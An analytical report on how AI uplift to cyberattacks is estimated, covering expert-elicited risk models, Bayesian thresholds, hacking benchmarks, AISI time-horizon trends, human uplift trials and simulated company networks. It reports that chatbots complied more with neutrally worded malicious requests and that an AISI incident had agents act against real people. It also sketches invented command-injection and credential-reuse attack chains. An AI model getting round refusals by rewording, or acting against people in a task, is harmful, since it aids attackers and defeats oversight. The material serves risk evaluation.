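| OC1 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing, then changing the bank details on a real invoice |
| OC2 | Organisations with sensitive data | Logging in with bought passwords, stealing data and threatening to publish it |
| OC2 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals |
| OC3 | Banks, retailers, telecom companies | Denial of service |
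| OC3 | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware |
| OC3 | Large firms | Ransomware |
| OC4 | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| OC4 | Electricity company serving several states | Sabotage |
| OC5 | Weapons and aerospace contractor | Espionage with malware that keeps rewriting itself |

The researchers then estimated a baseline for each scenario, which is the harm attackers would cause without real help from AI. Their published example is ransomware against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are groups of about ten people who rent their ransomware, get in through an unpatched web application, steal data and then encrypt it. The baseline is 10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

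These inputs are much less certain than they look. To get ten groups, the team started with about 700 ransomware crews, guessed that about 200 were the right size, and multiplied by the shares that attack firms of this size (40%), both steal and encrypt data (40%), and enter through a software flaw (29%). Other sources the team lists found data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases. Using 83% instead of 40% would double the number of groups and therefore the total. The figure of 200 attempts is a compromise between estimates of 150, 350 and 400. The two higher estimates assume a success rate of about 10%, although the model's own figure is 6.4%.

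The team checked the model's ransom estimate against actual payments. If all ransomware crews earned as much per person as these ten groups do in the model, ransoms worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. This comparison gives some support to the ransom estimate, but it does not cover victims' recovery costs, which make up about 80% of the modelled damage.

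### From test scores to attack rates

The researchers next estimated how AI changes each number. They looked at more than 20 sets of cyber tests and kept two: Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that companies had paid people for finding. They assigned one of the two to each quantity in the model. They then asked experts how often attackers would succeed at a given step if they had an AI model that could solve every task up to a specified one.

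They put these questions to nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, in a modified Delphi study. In a classic Delphi study, experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and estimate again. These nine gave two rounds of estimates with an online discussion in between. For each quantity and each of five tasks, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert gave 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, the ransomware attack on smaller firms.

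In the discussion, some experts said that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is not technical, since LockBit asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Experts also differed on how AI would affect the number of attempts. Some expected it to save most of the time spent finding flaws and writing exploits, while others doubted that gangs would want the attention that more attacks would bring.

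The experts also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing it. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wide ranges to reflect their uncertainty, but others did not.

To use the answers, the team had to decide which task marked the limit of existing AI. This was awkward because AI models do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The team had ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best agent they knew of had solved numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14 and nothing harder. It had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks. Murray and colleagues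 call the procedure imperfect and suspect that their scores for existing AI were out of date.

### Human and simulated experts

Repeating the study for the other eight scenarios would have taken too much expert time, so the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, in place of human experts. They gave it five roles, such as malware specialist and threat-intelligence analyst, and had one human expert look for implausible answers. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts.

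The human and simulated experts gave similar probabilities, which differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the estimates for attackers, attempts and damage were each 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In the full model, the human experts' estimate of how much AI raises the total was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

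No one can yet tell which group is nearer the truth. The agreement on probabilities is weak evidence for the simulated experts, because most baselines were already between 50% and 80% and had little room to rise. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because one language model played all five roles and so their opinions were not independent.

The table gives the simulated experts' figures for the ransomware scenario next to the baseline. Each entry is the most likely value, with the 5th to 95th percentile range in brackets.

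| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Getting in | 60% (25–90) | 66% (18–93) | 77% (25–92) |
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90) | 61% (10–92) | 60% (23–90) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% (25–90) | 76% (18–95) | 82% (26–95) |
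| Moving to other machines | 65% (50–80) | 70% (45–86) | 71% (46–89) |
| Encrypting the data | 80% (60–90) | 82% (69–93) | 84% (69–95) |
| Cost of recovery | $0.65m ($0.3m–$1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m–$1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m–$1.53m) |

The changes in individual rows are small, but their combined effect is large. Multiplying the most likely values for all the steps, as the team did for the baseline, gives about $260 million a year with the AI of late 2025 and about $590 million with the stronger AI. The team's own totals come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiplies them and repeats this 100,000 times. The most likely totals from the simulation are $103 million and $196 million, but the 95th percentiles are $1.7 billion and $2.9 billion. The two methods give different results because the distributions are skewed,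 with a long tail of high values. Anyone quoting a single figure from the model therefore needs to say which method produced it.

The AI of late 2025 raised the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing. It lowered the estimate for espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools would get in the way of skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This cuts off the high values and lowers the average, so at least part of the apparent drop is an artefact of the method.

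The team also calculated how much each quantity contributed to the change. Because the quantities are multiplied together, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. In the worked calculation, attempts rose by a factor of 1.5 and the chance of success by 1.64, so attempts account for 45% of the change and success for 55%. No single quantity contributed most in all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. A developer who tested only for better attacks, or only for more of them, would miss part of the effect.

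Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The numbers have also become outdated quickly. Mythos has now solved all of Cybench, so the column for the stronger AI applies to the quantities tied to that benchmark, and the model has no column for any AI more capable than that.

### How a new test result changes the estimate

Murray and colleagues store their estimates in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of boxes, or nodes, connected by arrows. Each node stands for something uncertain and has a list of possible states. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first, and a table of conditional probabilities gives the probability of each state of the second node for every state of the first. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes using such networks to define and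 monitor the thresholds at which developers act.

The Berkeley researchers sketch a network for phishing in which two nodes, AI writing skill and email filter quality, affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in fully automated, personalised messages, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, a language model detected 97.25% of phishing messages. If every mailbox had a filter that good, only about 1.5% of the personalised messages would both arrive and get a click, a reduction that a test of writing skill alone would not measure.

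The proposal describes updating in words only, so the following figures are invented. Before a test, experts think there is a 20% chance that a new AI model can move through a company network without help. A model with this ability would pass the test 90% of the time. A model without it would pass 15% of the time, by luck or through a flaw in the test. If the new model passes, the probability that it has the ability becomes

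(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.18 ÷ 0.30 = 60%.

The network then uses this to update the nodes that depend on it. If an attack succeeds 8.2% of the time with the ability and 5% without it, the expected success rate rises from 5.6% to 6.9%. With 200 attempts a year and $2 million in harm per success, expected annual harm rises from about $23 million to $28 million.

If the new model fails the test instead, the probability falls from 20% to about 3%, assuming good elicitation. If the testers used such poor tools that a capable model would fail half the time, the same failure lowers the probability only to 13%. The network thus quantifies the warning that a failed test is weak evidence of safety. Using it also requires evaluators to estimate how often their test gives the wrong answer, and few of them publish such estimates.

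Expert opinion can enter the network as if it were a small set of observations, so it matters less as evidence accumulates. For example, an expert's guess that 30% of attacks succeed might count as 10 observed attacks, 3 of them successful. If 20 of the next 40 real attacks succeed, the estimate becomes (3 + 20) ÷ 50, or 46%.

This would improve on thresholds that use words such as "meaningful". A few developers have already tried numerical thresholds. The coding company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking into critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped this criterion. Neither threshold includes a probability of harm.

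The Berkeley network is so far only an illustration. The researchers say there is no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, and no dataset of intolerable outcomes to check the network against. The most convincing of their proposed checks seems to be testing whether a network built on earlier data would have predicted later incidents. Even an accurate network could not determine how much risk is tolerable. The researchers regard that as a decision for society, made harder because the people exposed to the risk do not control it.

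### Two benchmarks for every step

Cybench and BountyBench are a weak basis for estimating the risk from nine kinds of attack. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to estimate the chance that a victim pays the ransom, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of the quality of the encryption. Many of the human experts found it hard to relate such puzzles to a ransom negotiation, and this was one of the steps on which they disagreed most. The largest estimated effect of existing AI was in the phishing scenario, though neither benchmark tests whether a model can deceive people. The simulated experts justified that estimate with what they already knew about AI-written emails, so the benchmark scores can't have influenced it much.

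The researchers admit that the fit is poor. They needed tests that AI had not yet mastered, with fixed scores and a clear order of difficulty, which ruled out most alternatives. They would prefer experiments that compare attackers with and without AI, but nobody can run one on a state's espionage unit, and such experiments only measure existing AI. The team now plans to add results from simulated networks and records of real incidents. This should help, although each additional test multiplies the combinations that experts have to consider.

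### Asking for the total directly

A simpler method would be to describe a new AI model in full to security experts and ask how much damage it will do per year. The experts could allow for what the formula leaves out, such as more criminals taking up a profitable attack or governments intervening when losses grow. They could also use much more information about the model than two scores.

The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that older forecasting research supports breaking a problem into parts. Experts who answer one broad question may also have different attacks in mind without realising it. With only a total, a defender could not tell which step to strengthen, and two experts who disagree could not see where they differ.

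The last point is the strongest, but breaking up the question can also hide disagreement. If experts agree on every part and still disagree about the total, their real disagreement is with the formula. Nobody has compared the two methods on AI-enabled attacks. Using both with the same experts would take little work compared with the original study, and a large gap between the two totals would be a sign that the formula lacks something important.

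### Rare and enormous losses

An average can also hide the events that matter most. In the invented example, ordinary attacks cost $20 million a year. A $10 billion attack like NotPetya, happening once in 500 years on average, would add another $20 million a year. If AI made it a once-in-100-years event, it would add $100 million, an increase of $80 million, compared with $29 million from ordinary attacks. Past records would be unlikely to reveal the change, because the chance of seeing no such attack in 30 years would be 94% at the lower rate and 74% at the higher one.

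Murray and colleagues recognise that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, meaning that rare disasters make up much of the average. Their method is badly suited to capturing that tail, for three reasons. They ask experts for the average damage, but people struggle to account for very unlikely events when they estimate an average by intuition. They fit the answers to distributions with a fixed maximum, so anything above it is impossible in the model. They also favoured common types of attack, so none of the nine scenarios involves destructive software that spreads by itself from company to company.

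The upper ends of the ranges do not fill this gap. The 95th percentile of $1.7 billion for ransomware means that, according to the simulated experts, there is a 5% chance that the *average* yearly loss is higher than that, not that losses will exceed that amount in one year out of twenty.

The researchers suggest modelling extreme losses separately and reporting the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. For California's law, this would be the probability of an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Berkeley researchers argue that Bayesian networks can help estimate such probabilities because they require only a list of the conditions that would have to occur together, not a history of catastrophes. For a repeat of NotPetya, these conditions might include a supplier whose updates reach thousands of companies, malware that spreads without an operator, and networks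 with few internal barriers. Supply-chain specialists and network operators could give rough probabilities for the first and third conditions, while tests of AI models are mainly relevant to the second.

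## Tests on single hacking tasks, with and without a human attacker

All the AI test evidence in the SaferAI risk model comes from two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. In both, an AI model attempts one self-contained task at a time. Such tests are cheap and a computer can score them, which helps explain why the SaferAI team had more than 20 benchmarks to choose from.

### How a hacking puzzle works

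The following capture-the-flag task is invented but typical. Evaluators set up a small website where customers type in a parcel number to track a parcel. They build in a flaw by having the site pass whatever the customer types to the server's command line. Elsewhere on the server they store a file with a random string, the flag. The AI agent gets the site's address, a Linux machine with common hacking tools and the instruction to find the flag. It has to notice the flaw, add its own command after the parcel number, locate the file and report the string. A program checks the answer, so nobody has to judge how good the attempt was.

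A model can solve a task once and fail it the next time, so AISI gives recent models five runs per task and averages the results. Each run ends when the model has used up its token budget, usually 2.5 million. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.

Cybench consists of 40 such tasks from four professional-level contests. Anthropic's Mythos Preview got a perfect score, but on only 35 of them, because technical constraints kept Anthropic from running the rest, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's cyber tests. Even so, Cybench can no longer separate the leading models from one another. It still has some use for testing weaker models. For example, *DoGNAVY-Exploit*, a November 2026 paper on teams of open models working in parallel, includes it alongside two harder benchmarks.

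### Benchmarks made from real flaws

Vulnerability benchmarks use flaws found in real software instead of planted ones. *CyberGym* (2025) has 1,507 of them, from 188 software projects. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw, usually crashing the program. If the input crashes the old version but not the repaired one, the agent has probably hit the right flaw. Some crashes don't happen every time, so the agent in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) submits each successful input several times.

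*ExploitBench* (2026), the paper on a later benchmark, reports that the best score on CyberGym was 20% in the early tests. Mythos Preview reached 83% in spring 2026. A harder successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 flaws from 139 projects, and the agent must find the flaw, prove that it is real and repair it. Building this benchmark meant dealing with software so old that modern agents could not run in its original environment.

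CVE-Bench, named after the public catalogue of known software flaws, tests agents on critical flaws in web applications. In the zero-day setting, the agent must find the flaw on its own. In the one-day setting, it receives information about the flaw, like an attacker who reads the vendor's security notice before the victim installs the patch. The criminals in the water-utility example needed only the one-day skill. In recent results from XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of similar web flaws and GPT-5.5 missed 10% (Johnson, 2026, *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*).

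Taking control of a program requires much more than making it crash, so *ExploitBench* divides the work into successive steps. For a flaw in a web browser, the attacker first learns where an object sits in memory, then forges an object, becomes able to read and write any part of memory, gets past the randomisation that hides where things are, and finally runs code of their choice. *ExploitGym* (2026) is larger, with 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, the engine of the Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. Evaluators can switch the usual defences on or off to see how much a model's success depends on a weak target.

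Scores for finding flaws and for exploiting them can diverge. Anthropic found that its Opus 5 had improved at finding flaws but remained substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. According to Anthropic's system card, a later model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on both ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

Even "exploiting" covers several skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes from the newer benchmarks that Mythos Preview is much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. XBOW found Mythos Preview excellent at finding flaws but less effective at exploiting them. XBOW attacks running websites, where an agent learns by trying things, while ExploitBench focuses on the layout of a program's memory. XBOW and ExploitBench may also have tested different versions of Mythos Preview, since Epoch AI attributes some of the early scepticism to a weaker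 version.

### AISI's suite of narrow tasks

AISI keeps its own tasks private. It had 95 in spring 2026 and 96 by the summer. They cover web attacks, cryptography, finding and exploiting flaws, and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and they fall into four tiers by the experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the numbers for a subset of 70 tasks that AISI uses to compare models over time.

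| Tier | Person who could typically solve the tasks | Tasks (of 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Has a technical job, such as data analyst, but little security experience | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The labels are approximate. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described apprentice tasks as needing less than a year's experience. According to the report, models were completing apprentice tasks in 2023 and completed their first expert tasks in 2025.

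In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of its attempts at the expert tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7 (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The lead over Mythos Preview is too small to mean much. All four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If that was the setup, GPT-5.5 succeeded three more times than Mythos Preview in 105 attempts.

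These are still the latest expert-tier results for leading models. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests in August after an incident in which agents acted against real people, and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its next major cyber result, reported in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), came from a simulated company network.

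### How fast the tasks are getting longer

To follow progress over several years, AISI estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. The method has four steps:

1. Give each task a length, the time a human expert would need for it. AISI timed people on more than a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest.
2. Run the model on every task and fit a curve to its success rate, which generally falls as tasks get longer.
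3. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 80%. For Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes.
4. Repeat for the best models of each period and fit an exponential trend to the results.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, and had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both performed well above that trend.

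Two independent estimates serve as comparisons. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software tasks, using data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The three estimates are close, given that the teams used different tasks and people.

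In summer 2026, AISI found that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to about 14 (*More compute, more capability*). The larger budget also makes the trend about 60% steeper, because newer models gain more from it than older ones. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the new doubling times in days. The last column of the table shows what each estimate would mean if it held for a year.

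| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| AISI, February 2026, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI, models of the past year, 2.5 million tokens | 67–91 days | 16- to 44-fold |
| AISI, models of the past year, 50 million tokens | 40–50 days | 160- to 560-fold |

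The last row is too uncertain to extrapolate from. The longest task in the suite took 12 hours as of May, so a time horizon of 14 hours is beyond anything AISI had measured. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Adding a few long tasks could lower the estimate considerably if they happened to be hard for AI, or raise it if they were easy. The evidence does support the weaker claim that the time horizon has doubled within months by every method tried.

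### Why scores can be too high

Cybench's tasks come from public contests, and contestants often publish their solutions. The flaws in CyberGym all have public patches. A model may therefore have seen the answer during training, or an agent with internet access may look it up during the test. Evaluators can prevent lookups by restricting network access, as the NVIDIA team did. They need private tasks, like AISI's, to keep answers out of training data, but outsiders can't inspect those tasks. Memorization can't explain every success, because agents in the CyberGym study also found zero-days and incomplete patches that nobody had reported.

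The instructions also help the agent. In the parcel example, it knows that the site has a flaw, that the flaw leads to a flag and that finding the flag ends the job. A criminal targeting a real delivery company doesn't know whether the site has a usable flaw, and has to decide what is worth stealing and when to give up. Most of these tasks also have no defenders. David Slater of Armadin, a company that sells AI-run attacks as a security test, told Axios that the field is testing "maybe the most bare bones fundamentals of capabilities."

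### Why scores can be too low

Budgets have the opposite effect. AISI and the testing company Irregular each reran some of their private tasks with far larger budgets than evaluators normally allow. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the budget. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

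A 50-million-token attempt cost AISI about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 96 tasks would cost about $4,800. Knowing when to stop is a bigger problem than cost, because a score that is still rising when the budget runs out is only a lower bound on the model's ability. AISI now recommends publishing the whole curve of success against budget.

An attacker can also make many attempts with a cheap model. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model from China, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. On tasks that both solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so one Opus run costs as much as about 45 V4-Pro runs. If attempts were independent, a model with a 5% chance of success at a harder task would have a 1 − 0.95⁴⁵ = 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. They are not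 independent, because a model that lacks a necessary idea will fail every time. Still, XBOW has seen cheaper models overtake more expensive ones when given more time, which it says did not work six months earlier.

Evaluators have no common standard for elicitation, and they set different budgets. Lyptus allowed 2 million tokens, AISI has used 2.5 million and 50 million, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Results also depend on the surrounding software. AISI had to add a tool that compresses the record of earlier work before its agents could make use of 50 million tokens. Two teams could therefore report 40% and 60% for the same model only because their budgets or software differed.

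### What saturation hides

A benchmark can't show which model is better once they all score close to 100%. Epoch AI gives this as one reason early comparisons made GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look alike. The gap in exploit development became visible only on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, both from May 2026. A government relying on the older benchmarks would have missed a large difference between two models that companies were about to release.

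Slater told Axios that his company's agents had passed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 it considered these benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". He was referring to benchmarks that predate ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and his company sells a more realistic alternative. But the new benchmarks may not stay useful much longer than the old ones did, since scores on CyberGym rose from 20% to 83% in less than a year.

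AISI's narrow suite has the same problem. Without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The cap keeps the measure usable by limiting what the models can do. The capped results are reasonable for comparing one year with the next, but they give a poor idea of what a well-funded attacker could do.

### Does capability still fall short of risk?

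Lukošiūtė and Swanda object that capability without adoption and harm is not yet risk, and better tests would not answer that objection. They expect attackers to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, requires less skill or gets past defences. The harm then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it brings in.

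The case study of three 2024 chatbots is now mainly of historical interest, but one finding about safeguards may still hold. The models complied with 64% to 81% of requests that stated a malicious purpose, but with 90% to 99% when the researchers asked for the same kind of help in neutral terms. They complied with only 8% to 34% of an older set of blunt requests, such as asking for instructions to hack into someone's accounts. Evaluators who test safeguards with blunt requests will therefore overestimate how well they work.

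Lukošiūtė and Swanda also said they would be more worried by an open model without safety training that answered much more accurately, or by software that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack. Both are now closer. AISI estimates that the best open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Google's threat analysts described a case from the second quarter of 2026 in which a criminal, already inside a cloud system, used an AI coding chatbot to build and run a mass password theft in under six hours (Morris, in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*).

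The argument still holds logically, since no one can work out from an ExploitGym score how many hospitals will lose their records. But people can no longer take reassurance from it. In 2025 it was fair to say that models could do more than attackers were doing with them. Later that year, however, attackers used AI for more than tests had shown it could do. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes that they used it to carry out much of an espionage campaign at a time when evaluations had found only limited ability to attack autonomously.

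### Trials with human attackers

An uplift trial provides the no-AI baseline that Lukošiūtė and Swanda asked for. Researchers recruit people with a known level of skill, assign them at random to work with or without an AI model, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't.

Meta ran an early trial in 2024 with 62 of its own staff, half of them experienced in offensive security. They attacked one practice system using only the internet, then a second using Meta's Llama 3 model as well. Meta found no significant improvement with the model. Because everyone used the model second, experience from the first attack should have made the model look more helpful than it was, unless the second system was harder.

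The main trial since then is reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026), which AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, which covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI.

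The effects were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical skills. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but these differences were not significant either. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. AI helped novices mostly on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as AI getting people started and keeping them motivated.

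A non-significant result does not show that AI makes no difference. Suppose 30% of novices can complete a chain alone and 48% can with AI. A trial would need about 110 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. RAND had fewer than 80 people in each group, spread across several skill levels, so its trial could easily have missed an effect that would matter a great deal if thousands of criminals had the same help.

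Safeguards also reduced the effect. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Testing with safeguards on is the right comparison for a developer deciding whether to release a model with them, but it understates how much an open model could help a criminal, because an open model would refuse much less.

Few other studies measure attack skills in people, and none of those below randomly assigned attackers to work with or without AI.

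- **A contest with AI teams.** In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a contest in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams, but among teams that solved at least one the advantage shrank to 70% (Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*). Much of the larger figure thus came from human teams that solved nothing. Elite teams gained most and less-skilled teams did worse with agents, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*.
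- **A single novice.** *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one beginner with an AI hacking tool for almost a year and compared the results with those of 29 earlier contestants. One person is too few to estimate an effect, but the field notes show how a beginner learns to use such a tool.
- **A live contest.** *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) recorded what contestants asked an AI assistant during a 24-hour event and ran autonomous agents on the same challenges. The design is suited to studying how people work with AI, and less so to measuring how much they gain.

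In *Decompiling the synergy* (2026), a study of reverse engineering, AI raised novices' comprehension by about 98%, to the level of experts, who gained little. According to a summary by EURECOM, the French research institute, detecting flaws was the worst use of AI in the study because of false alarms. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) tested 58 people on defence and found that AI help reduced both missed intrusions and false alarms about phishing. RAND's estimates, which are larger for novices, agree with the reverse-engineering study, while Hack The Box's results suggest the opposite. The difference may be that chatbots teach beginners while agents need a skilled person to direct them, but neither result is strong enough to settle the question.

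### What a good trial would cost, and how long it would last

Participants' pay gives a rough minimum for the cost of a trial. Paying 220 novices an assumed $50 an hour for eight hours each, the time RAND allowed on the harder tasks, would cost $88,000. A trial of that size could detect a gain of 18 percentage points. Detecting a gain of 5 points, from 30% to 35%, would take about 1,400 people per group, and pay would exceed $1.1 million. Recruitment, staff and building the test systems would be extra. A trial of experienced attackers would cost far more per hour.

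The larger drawback is the time it takes to run a trial and publish the results. RAND's trial ended in January 2026, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 the next month. RAND published the results on 28 May. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Opus 4.6 and a smaller Anthropic model, Sonnet, had solved every challenge from the trial. The models ran in Claude Code, a tool that lets them issue commands themselves. Each challenge took less than an hour, and the total cost was under $20.

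The researchers used simple prompts that required no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone able to install Claude Code can now do what nearly all of their participants could not. That inference is reasonable, but they did not test it with novices. In at least one run, a model used what another model had left on the target, so not every run began from a clean system.

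The retest changes what a trial should measure, because giving novices an agent that can complete a task alone mostly measures whether they can install and start it. Evaluators could run agents first and recruit people only for the tasks that agents fail. They could also reuse the results from the group without AI, which go out of date much more slowly, and recruit new participants only for the group with the latest model. This would save time and money, but the trial would no longer be strictly randomised, since the two groups would not come from the same pool.

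Sperisen and colleagues recommend moving to tests with defenders who can notice an attack and respond. These tests cost more to build, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. But a beginner with an agent that can solve any undefended puzzle in an hour may still fail against a company that spots the first clumsy attempt and disconnects the machine.

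## Attacks on simulated company networks

A hacking puzzle usually tests one skill at a time, but an intruder in a real company has to find out what is on the network, choose a target, move from one machine to the next and keep track of it all for hours or days. Evaluators test this in a *cyber range*, a simulation of a whole network in which an attacker must chain many steps. AISI first adapted public hacking puzzles, but they were too simple and represented security monitoring poorly, so it began to build its own ranges (Ghanem, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, 2025).

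### How a range works

The following range is invented and smaller than those AISI uses. Evaluators set up 12 virtual machines and connect them as a small engineering firm would: eight staff computers, a file server, a database, a backup server and the server that controls logins. They create 30 user accounts, fill the folders with plausible documents and plant a chain of weaknesses:

1. An unpatched program on the receptionist's computer lets an attacker run commands there.
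2. A folder that all staff can read contains a script with the database password.
3. The same password opens the backup server.
4. The backup server holds an old copy of the login server, from which an attacker can recover the administrator's password.
5. The administrator's account can open the firm's design files, which are the goal.

The AI agent gets a machine connected to this network, common hacking tools and an instruction to obtain the design files. Each weakness is a milestone, and a program records when the agent passes it. An agent that gets stuck after the third milestone scores 3 out of 5, so evaluators can compare models even when none of them finishes.

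Evaluators have to choose a token budget and a number of runs. The budget matters a great deal because an agent in an unfamiliar network uses much of it on dead ends. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the network, since an earlier run may have left passwords or tools behind. A run can take many hours, so they usually do only 5 to 15 per model.

Milestones like these require the designers to know the route in advance. SpecterOps, a security company that builds ranges for AISI, takes its routes from break-ins that clients have paid it to carry out. It promises "known completion paths" on its product page, *Cyber Ranges for AI*. A planted route guarantees that an attacker can solve the range. It also means the attack needs only techniques that some human already knows and that a model may have read about.

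### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a simulated company network that SpecterOps helped AISI design and build. Its planted attack route has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on this range and a smaller industrial one, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

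The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, which AISI equated to about 6 of the 14 hours that a human expert would need for the whole attack. The step count overstates how much of the work was done, because the remaining steps would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for the completed ones.

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of steps, about six for Opus 4.6. Someone can gain these extra steps by spending more money, without needing more skill.

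The first full solution came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs.

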